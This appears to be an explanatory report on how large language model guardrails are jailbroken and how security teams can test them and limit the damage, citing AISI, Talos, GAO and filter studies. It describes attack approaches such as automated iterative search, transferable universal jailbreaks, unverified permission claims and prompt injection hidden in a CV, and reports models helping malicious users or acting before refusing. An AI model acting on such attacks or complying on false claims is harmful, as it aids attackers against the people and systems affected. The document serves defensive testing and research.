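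Automated attacks can also use failed attempts to improve later ones. GAO's overview of malicious use describes attacks in which two or more AI systems work together to revise a request and judge each revision until one succeeds. The chance of success rises as the search goes on. Suppose that chance starts at 1% and each failure raises it by a tenth of a percentage point. After 50 attempts, the attacker has an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with 39% if the chance had stayed at 1%. How much an attacker can learn from a failure depends on the system, and a stock apology probably reveals less than a detailed refusal.

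A reusable jailbreak is most useful to an attacker who needs many answers. Suppose a harmful project depends on 20 separate questions, and each attempt at a question has a 1% chance of success. About 300 attempts per question, or 6,000 in all, would give the attacker a 95% chance of answering a given question but only about a 36% chance of answering all 20. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every question, so they only have to search once.

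By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, these jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information that was roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

Some attacks also transfer, meaning they work on models other than the one used to develop them. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that also worked on models the agents had not used during development. Transfer weakens a defence that relies on counting attempts, because an attacker can run the long search privately on an open-weight model and send the target only the few prompts that worked.

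### How long experts take to break a model

AISI measures how long an expert red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak, because counting attempts doesn't work well for jailbreaks that people design by hand. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

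This is a large improvement, but part of it is because the 10-minute attack only involved finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the second system required a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might again need only minutes. The comparison is also based on only two tests, both on biological misuse, which AISI calls one of the most heavily defended subjects.

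Other subjects have improved less. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reported that experts needed about 5 hours to break a model's safeguards on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests this is because companies build some of their monitoring models to catch only one kind of misuse, and because a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without getting in the way of ordinary users. Coverage also had gaps within subjects, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

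Davies also described only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. AISI reports that scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). In some cases a more capable model may even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

The newest figures are less exact. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card for the model, says AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-launch testing and developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them.

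FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol in July doesn't contradict the AISI result, because AISI's experts could develop new attacks and worked on versions that OpenAI was still fixing. The AISI result concerns cyberattacks, so its "hours" can't be compared directly with the 7 hours for biology. Still, it gives no sign that the time experts need has kept multiplying.

### When a plain claim is enough

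Automated search would matter less if attackers could get what they want by asking. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied prompt logs that malicious users had left on computers running AI tools, mostly for programming. *Keep going bro you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, reports that most of the time the user claimed to have permission, often by saying that they owned the target system, and the model complied without asking for proof. The report describes no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

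A user building a bulk-mail system asked a model whether the plan was legal. The model objected that the messages implied a relationship with the recipients that might not exist. When the user replied that the recipients had once belonged to the company's own site, the model reversed its judgement and supplied its own explanation for the file names that had suggested otherwise. In another case, a user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic. The user said it was to test a home network, but appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model began to refuse only after it had supplied a basic version.

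The models understood these requests well enough but couldn't tell whether the claims were true, so these failures differ from the ones that rewording produces. A criminal and a security tester with a signed contract may type the same sentence, and Talos considers such dual-use work the central difficulty for guardrails. Even a content filter that recognised every paraphrase would have this problem.

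Automation was common in the logs, but attackers usually used it to carry out the attack after the model had agreed to help. One toolkit ran intrusions without human involvement, from surveying the target to gaining a lasting foothold, and Talos found little or no sign of resistance from the models the toolkit used.

Talos's conclusion that guardrails "accomplished little" is somewhat stronger than its cases support. Some models repeatedly demanded proof of authorisation from users who claimed to be bug bounty hunters, and at least one refused to change data on a live system. One user argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. The guardrail kept the first model from helping, although it didn't stop the attack.

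The logs also come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so they might never include someone running an automated search with purpose-built software. Talos doesn't say how many requests the models refused. Nearly all the cases involve hacking, fraud or spam, where a claim of permission is often plausible. Such a claim would be less useful to someone asking for help with a biological weapon.

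In spring 2026, testers at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each to produce information for a feasible attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November. Two of the plans involved bombs and two targeted the electrical grid. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours. The prompts set off safeguards in every case, including refusals, deleted text and suspended accounts, but the testers got around them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

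The companies conceded that people can extract dangerous information from their products but objected to parts of the test. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), they said GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material, and that they had strengthened their safeguards since May. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, which the company treats as lower risk and moderates differently.

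The chatbots' safeguards had identified GAO's requests as ones to block, but the testers still got answers. One platform locked GAO's account only after giving it the information. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, so the first objection is a fair response to its claim that the chatbots did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months, but it doesn't affect whether the guardrails worked.

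GAO's test produced one success on each of four platforms, which isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, and GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience. GAO also withheld its methods to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether it used software. But if common techniques are enough to break a leading chatbot in half a day, many attackers don't need a large automated search. Together with Talos's logs, this is good evidence that automation isn't the main danger for every system.

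It is weaker evidence about systems that resist simple attempts. The table applies the formula to 10 attempts by a person and 1,000 by a program, assuming in both cases that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
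| 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |

The program adds almost nothing against the weakest guardrail, because a person would get through anyway. It makes the most difference at failure rates of 1% and 0.1%, where the program would probably succeed but a person would probably give up first. Automation therefore accounts for more of the remaining risk as developers fix the weaknesses that people can exploit by hand. There is also a practical example from February 2026, when AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

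Whether attackers run such a search depends partly on what other systems they could use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some leading models are far cheaper to break than others, and the user in Talos's logs who met refusals went elsewhere. Attackers who want general help with malicious code can do the same. Attackers have more reason to persist when only one system has what they want, as with a company assistant that has access to customer records, or a model with dangerous abilities that its less protected rivals lack.

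## How a security team can test its own guardrails

Published failure rates are only a rough guide to any one company's assistant. Researchers mostly test models by themselves, but a company adds its own system prompt, filters and data, and its customers ask about other subjects. To find out how well its guardrails work, the company has to test the finished product. It can use existing attack methods, so most of the work is deciding what counts as a failure, choosing the prompts and not drawing strong conclusions from small samples.

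### Permission, scope and severity

Testers need written permission from the system's owner, stating which systems they may attack, which accounts they may use and on what dates. They may also need permission from the supplier of the model or filter. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested only openly available filters because the terms of commercial services restrict adversarial testing. A supplier that doesn't know about the test may suspend the testers' account halfway through.

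The team then writes down what the product should and shouldn't do. A translation assistant on a company's website, for example, should translate customers' messages but shouldn't give mortgage advice. Some cases are harder, such as when a customer pastes in a threatening letter and asks what it means. The text is hostile, but translating it is the assistant's job. If the team decides such cases only after seeing the results, it may be tempted to choose whichever answer improves the score.

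Some failures matter much more than others, so the team should also set a separate limit for each level of severity. The table gives an example for an assistant that can look up customers' orders.

| Severity | Example of a failure | Limit in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Writes a birthday poem | 10% of attempts |
| Medium | Recommends a mortgage | 2% of attempts |
| High | Reveals another customer's order | None in 1,000 attempts |
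| Critical | Gives specific, usable help with a weapon | None in 3,000 attempts |

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, likewise recommend reporting the severity of an answer separately from whether the model complied.

If the assistant can use tools, the team also has to judge its actions. The evaluation company Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests in a sandbox with no internet connection. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, in 29.5% of cases a model took some action before refusing, which a reviewer who read only the final message would have missed.

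### Three kinds of test prompt

A full test needs harmful requests, out-of-scope requests and harmless ones. Established suites can supply many of the harmful and harmless requests. FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, covers malicious requests related to national security and public safety, and also checks for unnecessary refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. The lab lists this set as saturated, so a good score no longer distinguishes one model from another, though a bad score would still be a warning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a set of about 80,000 prompts, which includes sensitive but harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

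The company will probably have to write its own out-of-scope requests, because no public test suite covers its exact product. OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues' test of whether models stay within narrow roles, suggests including both plainly off-topic questions and off-topic questions that look relevant, since models did far worse on the second kind.

The best source of harmless requests is the product's own traffic, with personal details removed. Testing only with lookalikes, harmless requests that sound dangerous, would exaggerate how often the guardrails annoy customers, because most customers never write one. Old conversations can also supply harmful requests. Arena found its 735 harmful requests among 180,000 real conversations.

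The team needs to test each subject with several different requests, because results can vary as widely as they did among the four weapons in Unit 42's tests. It also needs to test the translation assistant in every language the assistant supports.

### Prompts the guardrail has not seen

Filter developers can also read public test suites and may have trained on them. Young compared ten filters from Meta, Google, IBM and others on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Detection rates ranged from 54% to 91% on the public prompts and from 3% to 50% on the new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

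Those ranges make the problem look more uniform than it was. The 3% appears to refer to a single category of new prompt. All nine filters in Young's results table scored between 24% and 51% on the full set of new prompts. The mix of prompts also affected the scores. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful. A filter that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless conversations right, so its score falls when they make up less of the test.

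This explains all of the apparent decline in the larger version of Llama Guard 3, whose accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young's other figures imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it was about equally poor at both. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard still gives a large drop: it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

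Some of the new prompts may not have been harmful. The published examples include questions about how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign and which household chemicals people should never mix. A filter that allows these has arguably made no mistake. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the same standard. The sample of 145 also gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Young acknowledges that the drop doesn't prove the filters were trained on the public prompts, because the new ones also differed in style.

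Even so, the fall for Qwen3Guard is large enough that a buyer shouldn't rely on public scores alone. A security team can also write its own prompts, and Scale Labs describes a sensible method. Its red-teamers wrote 91.5% of their prompts without targeting a particular model. A colleague who had written none of the prompts and seen no model's answers then chose which prompts to keep, removing duplicates and poor-quality ones. Someone who had seen the answers might have favoured the prompts that worked.

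The team should keep the new prompts private and set some aside for the final test. Once engineers have used a prompt to fix a filter, that prompt can only show whether the fix still works. It belongs in the regression tests, and the team needs a new one to replace it.

Even unseen prompts can't adapt to a defence as an attacker would if the set is fixed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed prompts are good for comparing two versions of a product because every version gets the same test. To learn how the product would hold up against a determined attacker, the team should also give experienced red-teamers time to study its responses and change their approach, and should report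 those results separately.

### Each layer, then the whole product

For each prompt, testers should record whether the input filter flags it, how the model answers with the filters off, whether the output filter flags that answer, and what a customer would see. The separate results show which layer needs work. They also show whether the product depends on just one layer, which the final result alone would not show. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, argues for reporting results both with and without safeguards.

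Testing each guardrail separately can't replace testing the whole system. Suppose the team sends the same 500 harmful requests to an input filter and to a model. The filter misses 100 of them and the model answers 50. If the two failed independently, about 10 requests would get past both. If the filter missed every request that the model answered, all 50 would get through. Filters and models often learn from similar data, so the true number could easily be closer to 50 than to 10.

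Small differences between the test system and the live one can invalidate the results. Young tried five filters with seven templates for presenting the prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point, but the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Two filters also sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, one of them in 13.6% of its responses. Test software that treats any unreadable verdict as "allowed" or "blocked" would misclassify these cases, so testers should count them separately and find out how the live product handles them.

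Engineers often switch safeguards off in a test environment to save money or make debugging easier, then forget to turn them back on. The test system may also have a strict filter that the live one lacks. As a precaution, the team can begin each run with a few requests that each layer is certain to block. If any get through, the team should stop and check the setup.

Readers of public scores should also check how the models were tested. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. The open-weight tests fairly simulate an attacker who has downloaded the model, but they don't show how it would perform behind a filter in a company's product.

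### Checking the grader

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so most teams use software to grade them. The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models and graded the answers in three ways. One method counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that standard, one family of attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same family succeeded in only 4 cases (2.7%). In many cases the target had repeated the request in English without answering it.

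The language model wasn't always the stricter grader. A third method, a trained classifier, found no successes for another kind of attack, while the language model gave that attack a success rate of 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues could not say which grader was right because they had no human labels for the individual answers.

A security team can avoid this problem by having two people label a random sample of answers without seeing the grading software's verdicts. The sample should include both answers that the software counted as guardrail failures and answers that it didn't. Matching totals don't show that the software is accurate, because if it wrongly flags ten answers and misses ten others, it will still report the right failure rate. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, recommends checking the software separately for each family of attack, since a good average can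 hide poor accuracy on one of them.

The team can then correct the reported rate. Let $r$ be the attack success rate according to the grader, $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes and $m$ the share of real successes that it misses. An estimate of the true rate is

$$t = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

For FAR.AI's grader, $f$ was 2.3% and $m$ was 23.6%. A reported rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 51%, and a reported rate of 3% would mean less than 1%. The grader therefore makes weak guardrails look better than they are and strong ones look worse. When the reported rate is low, people should read every apparent success, which is usually practical because there are few.

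### What a few failures can prove

Suppose 5 of 100 harmful requests get through. The observed failure rate is 5%, but another 100 requests of the same kind might produce 2 failures or 9. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent tests, a common formula, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

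where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows how the interval narrows as the test grows.

| Failures | Tests | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A guardrail can also pass every test and still have weaknesses. If the true failure rate were 3%, 100 independent tests would produce no failures about 5% of the time, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. A team that sees no failures in 100 tests therefore can't rule out a rate of about 3%, at which an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times. In general, $n$ tests with no failures rule out only rates above roughly $3/n$. The severity table's limit of no failures in 1,000 tests corresponds to a rate of about 0.3%, and none in 3,000 to about 0.1%.

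These calculations assume that each test is independent, which variants of one request are not. A thousand variants of one question mostly measure how the guardrail handles that question. If there are $m$ variants of each request, the test is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts, where $\rho$ measures how alike the results for variants of one request are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $\rho = 0.2$, ten requests with 100 variants each are worth about 48 independent prompts. If 5% of them got through, the interval would be about 1.5% to 15%, not the 3.8% to 6.5% in the table. A hundred requests with ten variants each would cost about the same to run but would be worth about 357 prompts. Testers should therefore spend their effort on writing more distinct requests, and publish the number of requests alongside the number of prompts.

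### Comparing measures

The ranking of two products can reverse when the measure changes. Suppose testers make up to 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, stopping when one succeeds. Product A fails on the first attempt for 20 of the requests and never fails for the others. Product B has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request.

| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
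| Requests that succeed on the first attempt | 20% | 5% |
| Requests that succeed within 20 attempts | 20% | 64% |
| Average attempts per success | 81 | 20 |

Product B looks four times as safe on the first measure but much worse on the other two. The first-attempt rate is a reasonable guide to how often casual misusers will succeed. The rate within a fixed number of attempts is more useful for teams worried about persistent attackers.

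A test that sends each request only once can't show whether a model would comply on a later try. In an extreme example, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2, an old model. It complied with none of them on a single try. After 100 tries at each request, their language-model grader found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by a person put the figure at about 42%. Newer models may do much better.

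Real results usually fall between Product A and Product B. 凤凰网 reports that MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model in Arena's test, complied in 44.2% of single runs and with 68.3% of requests within five runs. If every run had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have complied with about 95% of requests within five runs. Evidently the model refused some requests much more consistently than others. A team should therefore measure the success rate within a given number of runs directly, rather than calculate it from the single-run rate.

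Comparisons also need equal budgets. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack beat another by 32 percentage points on one model, but lost by 50 points after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts allowed for each. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many published evaluations use the same requests and judge but leave each attack with its original search budget, which limits direct comparison.

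A team can also account for persistence by measuring the effort an attacker needs per success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort spent on each request by the share of requests that succeed. For Product A, that is 16.2 attempts divided by 0.20, or 81 attempts per success. *TRACE* then divides this result by the same figure for an undefended model to show how much the defences multiply the effort. If the undefended version of Product A needed three attempts per success, its defences would multiply the effort by 27. The average can mislead, though, because a fifth of requests to Product A succeeded on the first attempt.

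In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure an attacker's effort by computation, because one attempt with a sophisticated attack can require far more of it than one with a simple attack. They tested two sizes of the same model. Attack success rates were nearly equal, at 99% and 94%, but reaching a 50% success rate took about 2.8 times as much computation against the larger model. Some of that difference may be unrelated to guardrails, because the total includes the computation the target uses to answer, and a larger model uses more. Within a single model, the computation needed also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so one overall figure may not describe the category that matters most to a company.

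An estimate in dollars is easier for managers to understand, but it depends on market prices. Timm and colleagues' method includes the price of each query, how common working jailbreaks are and how much it costs to confirm that one works reliably. If a provider halved its prices, the estimated cost of breaking its model would fall even if its guardrails stayed the same. A team that tracks its own product over time would do better to count attempts or units of text.

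MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which measures the difference between a model's normal safety score and its score under attack. MLCommons calls this difference the "Resilience Gap" and uses the same grader for both scores. Across 39 text models, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of the models received a lower grade. Among five models that also accept images, the average fall was 25.27 points. The gap separates the effect of the attacks from a model's ordinary weaknesses, but a team shouldn't choose a model by the gap alone. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has a larger gap than one that falls from 50% to 45%, but it is far safer under attack.

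Unlike these measures, the Artificial Analysis safety index penalises a product for refusing everything. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, which makes the test harder than mixing weapons questions with requests for recipes. The index leaves out subjects where the right response depends heavily on context or judgement, such as privacy and bias, so it covers only part of what a company may care about.

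A team that builds a similar score should check what a product that refuses everything would get. If the score is a simple average that gives refusals two thirds of the weight, that product would get 67%, which might look respectable. It is safer to report the two rates side by side and treat a fall in either as a problem.

### Outside testers and common standards

An outside tester can supply prompts and skills that the company lacks, and has less reason to want the guardrails to pass. Gray Swan, one such tester, has paid more than $1 million in prizes to participants in its competitions. Most public results from outside testers describe a model rather than a company's product, so they are more useful for choosing a supplier than for approving a launch.

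No agreed standard exists for judging whether safeguards are good enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with the share of harmless prompts their safeguards block. It also recommends separate results for each major way a developer offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The proposal concerns biological misuse by users of the most advanced models, but a company buying a customer-service assistant could reasonably ask its supplier for the same information. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations focus on the model and don't cover all the other safeguards, such as access controls and monitoring after launch.

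### Storing the results and repeating the test

A successful test leaves the team with a collection of harmful answers and the prompts that produced them. Anyone who stole the collection would have a tested set of jailbreaks for the company's product. The team should encrypt it, keep it apart from ordinary logs, limit access to named people and set a date for deleting it. Bug reports can refer to an answer by number, so nobody needs to paste the text into an email or a shared ticket. The team should also check whether any outside grading service keeps the data it receives. When testing for leaks of customer data, the team can fill the test system with invented customer records, so a successful attack doesn't expose real customers' data.

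For the most dangerous subjects, testers should stop once they have enough evidence of a failure, without asking for further details or checking whether the instructions work. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend protecting the people who label answers from unnecessary exposure to harmful material. They can often label an answer from a short extract, and the team can rotate the work.

Outside testers also need an agreement on how test data is stored. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic gives external evaluators access with settings that prevent the company from storing the content of their tests. This helps keep the evaluators' prompts private, but they are still responsible for any harmful answers they save.

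The team can delete most of the harmful text and still keep what it needs to repeat the test. MLCommons lists the datasets, configurations, run logs and grader versions as records for auditors. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a changed score comes from the product or from the test. If the team replaces its grader, it should grade some of the old answers with the new one before deleting them.

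The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a filter or a connected tool. A provider may update a hosted model without the customer doing anything, so the team also needs scheduled tests. GovAI recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

Using the same prompts before and after an update makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 5 of 100 prompts got through before the update and 10 got through after it. The confidence intervals, 2% to 11% and 6% to 17%, overlap enough that the increase might be due to chance. But if the original five all got through again, the only changes were five prompts that the old version blocked and the new one allowed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all five would be newly allowed is 1 in 32. That isn't proof, especially since a chat model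 can answer the same prompt differently each time, but it is a good reason to rerun those five prompts several times on both versions before releasing the update.

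## How to limit the harm when a guardrail fails

A security team can use testing to estimate how often a guardrail fails, but the rate will almost never be zero. The team also has to decide how much damage a failure can do. For most products, the damage depends less on the guardrail than on what the system can read and do.

### Why a guardrail is not a security boundary

A guardrail evaluates text, so rewording a harmful request can get it through. The guardrail lowers the chance that such a request succeeds but doesn't rule it out. A security boundary holds regardless of what a person types. For example, when a customer asks a bank's website for a statement, the server checks that the account belongs to that customer, however the request is worded.

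David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is so hard to fix. Web developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and outside text as one sequence, so developers can't separate them in the same way. If a company uses a model to score job applications, an applicant can hide text in a CV that tells the model to approve the application.

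Developers have tried training models to prioritize instructions, marking which text is data, and scanning for injection attempts. These measures can make attacks harder, but David C argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't have, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Companies should therefore treat it as a permanent risk and distrust any product that claims to stop it. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

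Access controls can back up a guardrail that protects customer records or an email account, because software outside the model limits what the model can reach. They can't stop the model from revealing dangerous knowledge it already contains. A developer can restrict who uses the model, but guardrails are still the main defence once someone has access. This is why the developers of the most capable models invest heavily in layered filters.

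### The same bypass in two products

Suppose an online shop uses the same model and filters in two products, and an attacker has found a bypass that works on both.

The first product is a public help bot that answers questions from the shop's published help pages. It can only reply and has no access to customer accounts, so the attacker can't get customer data from it. The attacker can make it write something offensive, then post a screenshot, or use it as a general chatbot at the shop's expense. The attacker might also get dangerous information out of the model, which could be serious if the information is hard to find elsewhere.

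The second product is an assistant that handles the support mailbox. It reads incoming messages, can look up any of 40,000 customer records, and sends replies. The attacker puts the bypass in an email that asks for other customers' records. If the bypass works, the assistant sends the records without anyone at the shop clicking on anything. If one such email in 1,000 succeeded, and each success exposed every record, the average would be 40 records exposed per email, compared with none for the help bot at the same failure rate.

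David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In the shop's case, a stranger would have the customer database and the company's email account. The table shows how the shop could reduce the damage, with each row adding to the ones above.

| Restriction | What a successful attack could still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Send any customer's record to any address | None until an attack succeeds |
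| The assistant can open only the record that matches the sender's address | Expose one record per email | It can't help with a relative's order |
| It can send email only to the address on that record | Send a customer their own data, or a false or rude reply | Customers who have changed address must phone |
| An employee approves any reply that contains account details | Send a false or rude reply without account details | Staff time and slower replies |

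Software outside the model has to enforce these restrictions, because a system prompt instruction to open only one record would just be another guardrail. The restrictions in the second and third rows work best together. If the attacker forges a customer's address, the assistant will open that customer's record but send the reply to the customer.

### What each design choice costs

The simplest way to limit harm is to narrow what a product can do. An assistant that only answers questions about deliveries doesn't need access to payment details. In the strictest version, the model only chooses among replies the company wrote in advance, so even a successful attack produces an approved reply, but customers with unusual questions get no useful answer. Relying on the model to refuse off-topic questions is more flexible but less reliable, and it can also block legitimate questions. In Lei and colleagues'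 tests, the model that best resisted disguised off-topic questions also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

Developers can also keep untrusted text apart from instructions. The easiest method is to mark where outside content begins and ends. David C, citing work by Microsoft, says this can make injection harder. Marking takes almost no work, but the model can still follow instructions inside the marked text. A stronger design uses two models. The first reads the customer's email, has no tools, and can only fill in a form with an order number and one of six types of request. The second has the tools but receives only the form. An attacker might get the first model to fill in the form wrongly, but can't use it to pass along a paragraph of instructions. However, the second model also doesn't receive useful details the form has no field for, such as that the parcel went to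 a neighbour.

Software can check some outputs without a language model, for example by holding back any email that contains two customers' account numbers or a link to an unfamiliar site. These rules are predictable and need little computation, but they catch information only in a form they were written to match, and they sometimes stop a legitimate message. A content filter can catch more, but it takes more computation and may delay the answer. Blocking known bad phrases in incoming text is a much weaker defence because attackers have endless ways to reword them, as David C points out.

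Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. David C recommends a simple version that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do. This would prevent the theft in the example, but it would make some useful assistants impossible. For instance, an assistant that managed a director's calendar would lose access to the calendar as soon as it opened a message from outside the company.

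Human approval is best for rare actions with serious consequences, such as large refunds. If the shop's assistant sends 2,000 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approving all of them would take nearly 17 hours of staff time. Employees who approve hundreds of harmless messages may stop reading them carefully. If only 3% of replies contain account details, approving just those would take half an hour. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and data, because an attacker may have influenced the model's summary of what it is about to do.

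### When layers help

Suppose two content filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful requests will get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% will still get through, and the second filter adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each filter misses a share $m$ of harmful requests and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

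$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $m = 10\%$ and a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% of harmful requests get past both filters, nearly four times as many as with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Filters that use similar models and learned from similar examples probably have fairly high correlations. The formula also describes harmful requests that weren't designed to evade the filters, but an attacker searches for requests that both filters miss. Even with independent errors, about 300 independent attempts would give an attacker a 95% chance of getting at least one request past both.

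A second filter can also block more legitimate users. The table shows the results if each filter also wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and all errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 2% |
| Two filters, and either can block | 1% | 3.96% |
| Two filters, and both must agree to block | 19% | 0.04% |

Blocking a request only when two filters both flag it nearly eliminates false positives but almost doubles the misses. An operator can reduce the misses by making the first filter much more sensitive than it could be if it blocked requests alone. The first filter then misses little, and the second clears most of the harmless requests that the first one flagged.

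The best second layer of defense is often a control that doesn't depend on judging text, such as a limit on which records an assistant can open. The limit applies regardless of the prompt, so even if a prompt bypasses the filter, the assistant still can't open restricted records.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a layered filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used separate classifiers for requests and answers. Attackers got past it by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. The new system evaluates the answer together with the request while the model is still writing.

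In early tests, red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the previous system and 2 in 226,000 against a version that judged the whole exchange. But that version ran a large classifier on every conversation and needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, the researchers put a check that uses less computation in front of it.

The final version begins with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces internally as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations for each piece of text, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with nearly equal weight, to decide whether to block. Because a suspicious score from the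 probe leads only to a second check, the probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

The probe and the classifier also make somewhat different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they tested it on, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

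The table compares the four versions that the researchers tested.

| Version | Computation (previous system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
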